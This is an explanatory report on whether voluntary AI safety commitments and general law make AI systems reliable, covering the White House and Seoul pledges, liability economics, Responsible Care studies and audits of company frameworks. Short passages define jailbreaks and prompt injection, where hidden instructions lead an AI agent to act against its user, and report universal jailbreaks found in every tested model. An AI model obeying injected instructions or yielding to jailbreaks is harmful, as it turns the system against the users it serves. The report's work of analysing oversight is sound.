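# Do voluntary commitments and existing law make AI systems reliable?

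## What companies promised and which laws already apply

Voluntary commitments are public promises that AI companies make without being legally required to, and breaking them carries no penalty of its own. The best-known set dates from July 2023, when seven American developers told the White House that they would test their models before release, guard them against theft and report on their weaknesses. Sixteen organisations from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made further promises in May 2024, around a summit in Seoul. The same companies were selling products in countries that already had laws against misleading customers, acting carelessly and selling dangerous goods. Nobody wrote those laws with AI in mind, but an AI company can do much of what they forbid as easily as any other company can. Whether the promises or the laws make AI systems more reliable is an open question,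 and the answer depends in part on what "reliable" means.

### Ordinary and adversarial failure

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the refund within the week and did not get it. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The chatbot gave the wrong answer to a routine question, without anyone attacking the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, lists this kind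 of failure among "hallucinations", the usual word for false information that a model makes up. The evidence may not support that label here, since Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of software its chatbot was.

Other failures are adversarial, meaning they appear only when a person or hostile input deliberately pushes a system to misbehave. Developers fit their models with safeguards, which are technical or operational measures against harmful or unintended behaviour, such as training a model to refuse questions about making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. The UK government's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.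 In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a website or database. An AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as writing text) reads them and then acts against the user's interests.

Reliability, broadly defined, is how consistently an AI system does what it is supposed to do, both in ordinary use and when someone tries to make it fail. Engineers often define it more narrowly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, uses an international definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". It treats security against attack as a separate property.

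*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out attacks. It divides reliability into consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes when a tool times out or a user rephrases the request), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety (how bad its failures are). To measure how consistent outcomes are, the researchers run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes, and average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at a task scores 0 for that task. One that succeeds on nine attempts in ten scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores a perfect 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy. Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, Rabanser and colleagues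 found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be more reliable.

This section needs the wider definition because promises and laws tend to cover different failures. Most of the testing that companies promised concerns misuse and attacks, whereas a customer who is told the wrong refund rule has to rely on ordinary law.

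### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, in a second round that the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

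1. Red-team models, that is, have people or programs deliberately look for their failures, both inside the company and with independent experts. The tests should give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
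3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against outside theft and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or other markers of origin, so that people can tell when audio or images come from an AI system.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, its limitations, the uses for which it is and is not suitable, and the results of adversarial testing.
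7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Red-teaming, bounties and public reports bear most directly on reliability, and all three concern finding and disclosing failures. The White House wrote in the preamble that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release. But none of the eight commitments sets a failure rate above which a company must withhold a model. If a developer red-teams a model, finds a jailbreak, describes it in the report and releases the model the same week, it has arguably kept its commitments.

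The July text was also narrow in scope. Where it refers to particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the September version replaced this threshold with each company's own most advanced model. Without that change, the promise to red-team might never have applied to a signatory whose models trailed the leaders.

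On the day of the first signing, Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. President Biden's executive order on AI followed, but it did not survive the change of administration. The commitments formally remained in effect, and in September 2026 President Trump's White House added a voluntary accord of its own.

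### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, went further on when to stop. Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. All sixteen reaffirmed the eight practices on the White House list. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them.

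In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, companies commit to assessing a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how their safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds. They will further develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no measures can keep it there, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

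This is the strongest promise in either document, but its force depends on the company's own judgements. The company chooses the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. On one reading, a company about to cross its own threshold could change the threshold, publish its reasons and still comply.

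The frameworks that followed work largely by "if-then" rules. For example, under the version of OpenAI's framework current in December 2025, if a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, it reaches the "High" level, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, it reaches the "Critical" level, and the safeguards must be in place during development.

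METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such documents. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. It looked for nine components:

| Component | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
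| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Four companies (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) had policies that lacked conditions for halting development. All four had signed the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

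Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that speed up AI research, though Cohere's also covers insecure code and discriminatory outputs in normal use. Most would not apply if an AI system told a customer a false refund rule. Even for the risks they cover, the frameworks are less exact than the rules for aircraft or nuclear plants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that they typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

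### What general law does

General law is law that applies to AI but was not written for it. Its branches differ in who can use them and whether they take effect before or after someone is harmed. The agencies below are American, but many other countries have counterparts.

Consumer protection law forbids businesses from deceiving customers or unfairly injuring them. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal rule, state attorneys general enforce state versions, and many state statutes also let customers sue. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice, and the agency need not prove intent. Enforcers usually act after a product is on sale, though they can act beforehand against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury. Consumer protection law can also give a voluntary commitment some indirect legal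 force. If a company tells the public that it tests its models in a certain way and it does not, the statement may be deceptive. The Commission has long used that argument against firms that broke their own privacy policies.

Negligence and product liability let an injured person claim compensation, normally after the harm has happened. In negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused damage. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, a variant that also required an inaccurate statement and reasonable reliance on it. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.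 Product liability depends on whether the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and for some kinds of defect the claimant need not prove carelessness. Defendants dispute whether a chatbot is a "product" in this sense.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as health or safety. States, cities and counties bring most of these cases. A private person can usually sue only after suffering an injury different in kind from everyone else's. The court can order the defendant to stop or to pay to repair the damage. American governments have used the doctrine against makers of opioids and lead paint, with mixed results. It suits harms that spread over a whole population. Courts generally apply it after the harm has begun, although they can also restrain a threatened nuisance.

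Federal agencies have recall powers over particular kinds of goods. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration covers vehicles, the Food and Drug Administration covers medical devices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers many household products. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, knowing that the agency may be able to compel one. An unreasonable risk can be enough to justify a recall, so it can happen before anyone is injured, but only after the product has reached users. For software, the remedy may be an update. No agency has a comparable general power over chatbots.

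Export controls apply earliest. A company must get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. Only the government can invoke these rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs most of the controls on civilian technology with military uses. Officials examine who will receive the item and for what purpose, but not how often it gives wrong answers, so any effect on reliability is a by-product.

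General law therefore leaves testing a chatbot before release mostly to its developer, but newer statutes such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act make parts of the voluntary system mandatory.

### From a promise to fewer failures

A promise or legal duty makes an AI system more reliable only if the company carries it out, doing so changes what the company does, and that change makes the system fail less often. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

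A developer that promises outside red-teaming and then hires a team to attack its new model for two weeks has kept its promise. But if it would have hired the team anyway, the promise has not changed its conduct. Even if the testing is new, the failure rate may not change, because the team missed a weakness or the developer released the model without fixing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited time or access to the model.

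What a company would have done without its promise is the hardest part to observe. According to METR, the first safety framework appeared in September 2023, eight months before Seoul; its August 2024 comparison covered three, and by December 2025 there were twelve. The Seoul deadline probably explains some of that growth, but not the policies that came before it, and some later publishers may have been following competitors or preparing for legislation. Audits of public documents have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues credit a company with meeting part of a commitment, they have found published evidence that it does what it promised, but the evidence doesn't show whether the company does so because of the commitment. Partly for this reason, they recommend that signatories publish follow-up reports. Such audits can also miss compliance, since a company may keep a promise about security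 and disclose nothing.

Improvements in AI systems don't show that voluntary commitments work either, because they can have other causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that hallucinations have generally become less common since January 2025. But better training methods and access to tools can reduce hallucinations, and companies have commercial reasons to want both. The AI Security Institute found that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak, for requests about biological misuse, as another released six months earlier. This is encouraging evidence about safeguards, but it doesn't identify the cause, which might be a safety framework, fear of scandal or the Institute's own work with developers. Comparing signatories with other companies would be of limited help, because the companies that sign first may be those that were already doing the most on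 safety.

Legal records can overstate or understate how much general law improves AI systems. Air Canada admitted in February 2023 that its chatbot had used "misleading words", and its representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ruled a year later. If the airline updated the chatbot when it said it would, it was responding to a customer's complaint rather than the judgment, though the prospect of a claim may have helped. In other cases, a company may fix a fault because its lawyers fear a suit, and if no suit follows, no court file records the improvement.

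## What theory, expert surveys and other industries suggest

Suppose that an AI company cares only about money. It will keep a promise, or obey a legal duty, when doing so costs no more than it can expect to lose through a breach:

*c* ≤ *q* · *S* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

Here *c* is the cost of compliance, and *q* is the chance that someone detects a breach and penalises the company for it. The cost of compliance includes sales lost when testing delays a model's release. If the company is penalised, it loses *S* after *T* years. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less a loss matters to the company for each year of delay.

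When a company breaks a voluntary promise, *S* is mostly damage to its reputation, which may lead customers to leave and politicians to lose patience. This can happen within days of a leak, so *T* can be short. But *q* is low, because nobody has the job of monitoring the White House commitments and outsiders may never learn that a company cut its testing short. Under general law, *S* includes damages, fines and the cost of changing the product. But *q* often depends on whether an injured person notices the harm, traces it to the company and thinks a lawsuit is worth the trouble, and *T* can run to years. Jake Moffatt, for example, waited more than a year for a ruling on a few hundred dollars.

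Real companies have other motives, such as their engineers' pride and the wish to sell a product that works, which lower the net cost of compliance. A promise changes what a company does only when that cost is above zero but below the expected penalty for breaking it.

For example, a precaution might cost $60,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying, and a company that had to pay for every such harm would buy it. But if only half of these harms lead to payment, the precaution saves the company $50,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the company skips it. In the formula, skipping the precaution adds one percentage point to the chance of harm, and the company pays half the time, so *q* is 0.5% and *S* is $10 million. The company would buy the precaution if at least 60% of these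 harms led to payment.

Delayed payment can have the same effect. If a company has to pay for every harm, but only six years later, and it discounts at 10% a year, it values the saving at about $56,000 and again skips the precaution.

### Companies that cannot pay

Economists distinguish two reasons why an injurer may pay too little for a harm. One is that nobody brings the injurer to court, which *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) calls the "disappearing defendant" problem. The other is that the injurer loses in court but cannot pay the full award, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

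In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage. It can lose at most $30,000, so it behaves as if that were the full damage. A company with $5 million would likewise treat the $10 million harm above as a $5 million one, and would skip the precaution even if every victim sued. Such a company may also enter a business that it should have stayed out of. Insurance does not fully solve this problem. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the injurer would never have borne, so the injurer may not buy the policy. If it does, and the insurer cannot observe how careful it is, it has even less reason to take care.

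A company's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell shows that negligence gives a company with few assets a stronger reason to take care, because proper care removes its liability entirely. In the worked example, buying the precaution would remove the whole 2% risk of having to pay, instead of half of it as under strict liability. Even if only half of harms lead to payment, the company saves $100,000 on average by spending $60,000. This assumes that courts can tell what proper care is, which is a strong assumption for a new kind of AI system.

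*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers usually know more about their models than officials do, and large developers can pay for most individual injuries. Both facts favour liability. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and people who suffer small or untraceable harms rarely sue, so the case for regulating these risks is stronger. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also by Shavell, concludes that using both is generally better, because regulators lack knowledge and lawsuits don't make injurers pay for all the harm they cause.

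### Promises in a race

Safety precautions burden an AI developer largely by slowing it down, and how much the delay matters depends on its rivals. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. Each team either follows or ignores safety precautions for the whole race. Precautions cost money, and a team that ignores them moves *v* times as fast. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it. But a team that ignores precautions has some probability of losing everything it has won in a disaster. The model has a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

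If *v* is 1.5, two careless teams do better than two careful ones when the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*v*, or one third, because they reach the prize sooner. But carelessness keeps spreading until the chance of disaster passes 1 − 1/(3*v*), or about 78%, because a careless team beats a careful rival to the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, most teams are careless even though they would be better off if they were all careful.

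In the model, a regulator that punishes every careless team helps in the middle range but does harm below it, where speed is worth the risk. Early in a technology's life, the regulator may not know which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore let teams offer each other a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both agree. A team that refuses remains free to race. A team that pledges and then cheats is slowed down, either by its partner, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution. They report that these pledges produce more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking elsewhere.

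The pledges in the model are voluntary to enter but binding afterwards, unlike the White House and Seoul commitments. The model also assumes that a team can see when its partner cheats, which is hard when companies test their AI systems in private. In a disaster, only the careless team loses its winnings, and the public is not harmed. If the model counted harm to the public, being careful would be the better choice even when disaster was much less likely, and the argument against punishing careless teams that never pledged would be weaker.

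### Responsible Care and other programmes

For years, American chemical companies belonged to an industry programme that did not penalise them for breaking their promises. The industry's main trade association launched the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989 in response to a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much, and each company assessed its own progress. AI safety frameworks give developers similar freedom.

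King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from a federal register of toxic releases, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms with worse records for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than other firms, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The results show no sign that the programme helped, though they do not establish that it did harm. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the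 same years, so the total alone might have made Responsible Care look like a success.

Firms chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect the plant under study. In an example from the researchers' earlier working paper, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might give Dow a reason to join but should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

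Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. The estimate would be misleading if firms transferred cleaner techniques between their plants, for example if Dow took them from New Jersey to Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain, though the lack of a benefit is more consistent across the two versions of the study. In the working paper, which used a smaller sample, membership had no effect on pollution relative to plant size in most analyses and raised it by 7–9% in a few.

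Yet the same two economists found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

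One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas routine pollution mostly harms neighbours. A company therefore has reason to follow good advice on preventing accidents even if nobody checks. AI developers may likewise be readier to keep promises that protect their own business, such as guarding model weights against theft, than promises that mainly protect other people.

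These findings concern an earlier, weaker form of Responsible Care. The programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a later study of accidents. On voluntary pollution programmes more generally, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them effective, some that found no effect and some that found them counterproductive.

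Part of the difference may lie in what regulators do. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when officials closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. If this carries over to AI, routinely inspecting all developers would do more to make them keep their commitments than threatening a company into making one, and commitments would have the least effect on the developers that most need to improve.

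King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators inspect one another. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, who faced little economic competition, and it could turn to the federal nuclear regulator. Twice the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

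### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary programmes are quicker to adopt and revise than laws. Vidovic and colleagues note that policymakers can use them without an act of Congress. Reicin argues in *The Case for Teaching Industry Self-Regulation* that they fill gaps where the law is slow or absent, though he heads BBB National Programs, which runs such schemes. A company can revise its testing rules when someone discovers a new kind of jailbreak, whereas a legislature would have to amend a statute.

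There is also a case for trying rules out before making them law. Han and colleagues cite the old dilemma that officials cannot foresee a new technology's effects until people are using it, and by then it is hard to control. Lawmakers could examine companies' safety frameworks before writing statutes such as SB 53. If the first frameworks had proved unworkable, companies could have dropped them more easily than a legislature could have repealed a law.

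A voluntary programme can also work without every company taking part in good faith. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which some firms cut pollution while others free-ride. The firms that cut pollution do so because they would lose more if the programme failed and stricter regulation followed. In AI, a few leading developers might decide that keeping their promises is cheaper than facing a harsh statute. They would have less reason to keep them if they came to think a statute was unlikely.

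Voluntary codes can also affect court cases. King and Lenox observe that a chemical company accused of causing damage could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. An AI developer could use its safety framework in the same way. This would be useful if the framework described good practice, but it would reduce the legal consequences of carelessness if the company followed the framework only on paper. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay from the Tuck School of Business, that the more effective programmes face pressure from outside groups or government, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a forum for writing new rules.

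### Where the comparison with AI fails

The chemical studies were possible because American plants had to report their toxic emissions every year. King and Lenox warn that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish no equivalent yearly count of jailbreaks or wrong answers. Such counts would also be hard to compare between companies, because a company that looks harder for failures will find more of them.

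Researchers also lack a good comparison group for the White House AI commitments, because most of the leading American developers signed them within months of one another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their working paper that in other concentrated industries, too, it is difficult to tell what a programme did when nearly every firm joins at once. Researchers studying Responsible Care had many outsiders to compare members with, because only 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms belonged in 1990.

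Unlike factory owners trying to limit pollution, AI developers also face attackers who search for new jailbreaks, so a safeguard can get worse without the developer changing anything. The economists also had a decade or more of data on plants that changed slowly, while AI developers replace their models much faster.

Like nuclear operators and unlike chemical firms, the leading AI developers are few in number, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. But they compete hard for customers, and no AI regulator in the United States has the kind of power that the nuclear regulator had to shut a plant.

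### What experts expect to work

Researchers can also ask specialists which measures they expect to help. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts rated 27 measures by whether they would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Eight measures stood out:

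| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Company governance focused on risk | 59–79% |
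| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |
| Risk limits, set by a third party, that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |

At least 91% of the experts also considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. That makes it harder for a developer to argue that it does not know how to carry them out, though they may still be expensive.

The survey is much weaker evidence about voluntary commitments. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. In terms of the formula, the experts were judging only what happens after a company complies. Only six of them (7.9%) worked in industry, where they might have seen how companies carry out such measures. The percentages also show how many experts agreed rather than how much risk each measure would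 remove, so even if 80% expect audits to help, the benefit could be small.

Informed people have been wrong about self-regulation before. A working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reports that policymakers praised Responsible Care as a model for other industries despite scarce evidence that it worked. Expert opinion is more useful for deciding what to test next. It can also show how a promise differs from the measure that experts endorsed. For example, the experts rated limits set by a third party, but under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own.

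## Audits of what companies have published

Outsiders checking whether an AI company has kept its commitments usually have to start with what it publishes. They break each commitment into specific questions, look for answers in the company's documents and add up the points. Wang and colleagues did this for the White House commitments. They wrote 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories, making 480 judgements in all.

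### From a promise to a score

Each indicator is a phrase taken word for word from the commitments. For instance, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators, which check whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect disloyal staff, and gives access only to people who need it for their jobs.

The researchers collected blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents, and used an AI search service to find others they had missed. They counted only each company's own disclosures up to 31 December 2024, so leaks and newspaper reports did not affect the scores. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

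Under the seventh commitment, one of the vaguer ones, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company named such a team and whether its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Adobe had written about its AI ethics engineering team and some of the team's work, but it scored 0 because the researchers found no clear evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety staff.

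The seventh commitment has three other indicators, and Adobe earned a point on one of them, for detecting and blocking images of child sexual abuse. That gave it 25% on the commitment. Across all 30 indicators it earned 11 points, or 36.7%. A point for its ethics team would have raised the total to 40%.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering these teams. Both had described pre-launch safety checks and authorised their teams to block malicious users. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0.

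### What the 16 companies disclosed

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed ten months after the second group, came last with four points (13%). Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the abstract of the version published in October 2025 and as 53.3% in the results section of their current preprint. The second figure matches the 256 points in the preprint's table.

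Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section, and the whole difference comes from Palantir. The researchers list Palantir in their text among eleven companies that scored 0, but their table gives it all three points. Weight security ranks last with either figure, but the discrepancy shows how much one company can change an average across 16.

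Companies scored highest on watermarks and other markers of origin, averaging 92%. Many earned full points there because they made no audio or images to label. Anthropic received four points this way. Without those indicators, it would have scored 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

The indicators on testing are more relevant to reliability, and most companies did poorly on them. The average score for red-teaming was 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests covering every area of risk that the White House listed. Five companies (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) had published results from adversarial tests of their flagship models. Amazon had described red-teaming its Nova models but had not given the results, so it did not earn that point. In contrast, all 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which they would want customers to know anyway.

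A company earned the point for publishing adversarial test results however bad they were, since the commitments set no maximum failure rate.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but this accounts for less than seven percentage points of the 33-point gap.

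The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored higher than the eight that signed that September, 69% to 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pattern is the opposite of that in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, which firms with worse records were more likely to join.

### Which companies published a safety framework

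The Seoul signatories' promise to publish safety frameworks, due by February 2025, is easy to check. Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories by December 2025, according to METR. The organisation also keeps an online list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which in December 2025 accounted for all 20:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
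| Published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Of the original 16 companies, ten had published a framework, two had published something narrower and four had published neither. More recent evidence covers only some of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026.

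These companies may have unpublished rules, but they promised to publish them. All six are still listed as signatories because nobody has the job of removing them.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Counting frameworks gives a vague one the same weight as a detailed one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks, graded the contents of all twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

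The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Each criterion has a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. A framework scores 10% if it barely mentions the practice, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 90% if it covers the practice comprehensively. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will".

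One criterion is whether a framework clearly states the most risk the company will accept. A company could state this limit as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons, or it could describe a scenario in words. Most companies instead used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. All twelve scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance.

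Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also imagined a composite framework that took the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score 54%, or three times the median. (They give 51% in the abstract, because their summary puts the best practice in risk analysis at 28%, while their results put it at 39%.)

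The composite weakens one excuse for a poor framework, because a company cannot easily claim that a stronger commitment is impossible if a competitor has already published it. The composite and the median company differed most in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described anything like a senior executive responsible for risk. Other industries have used such arrangements for decades. Even the composite scored only 39% in risk analysis, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well for advanced AI.

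The low scores also reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and note that AI risk management is young compared with the industries they drew the benchmark from. Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework contained about a third of what the researchers would want from one, not that the company broke two thirds of its promises.

A high score would not guarantee a reliable model either. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could earn points for defining a threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also fail to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

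SaferAI also had a stake in one of the results, because it contributed to G42's framework, which finished third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

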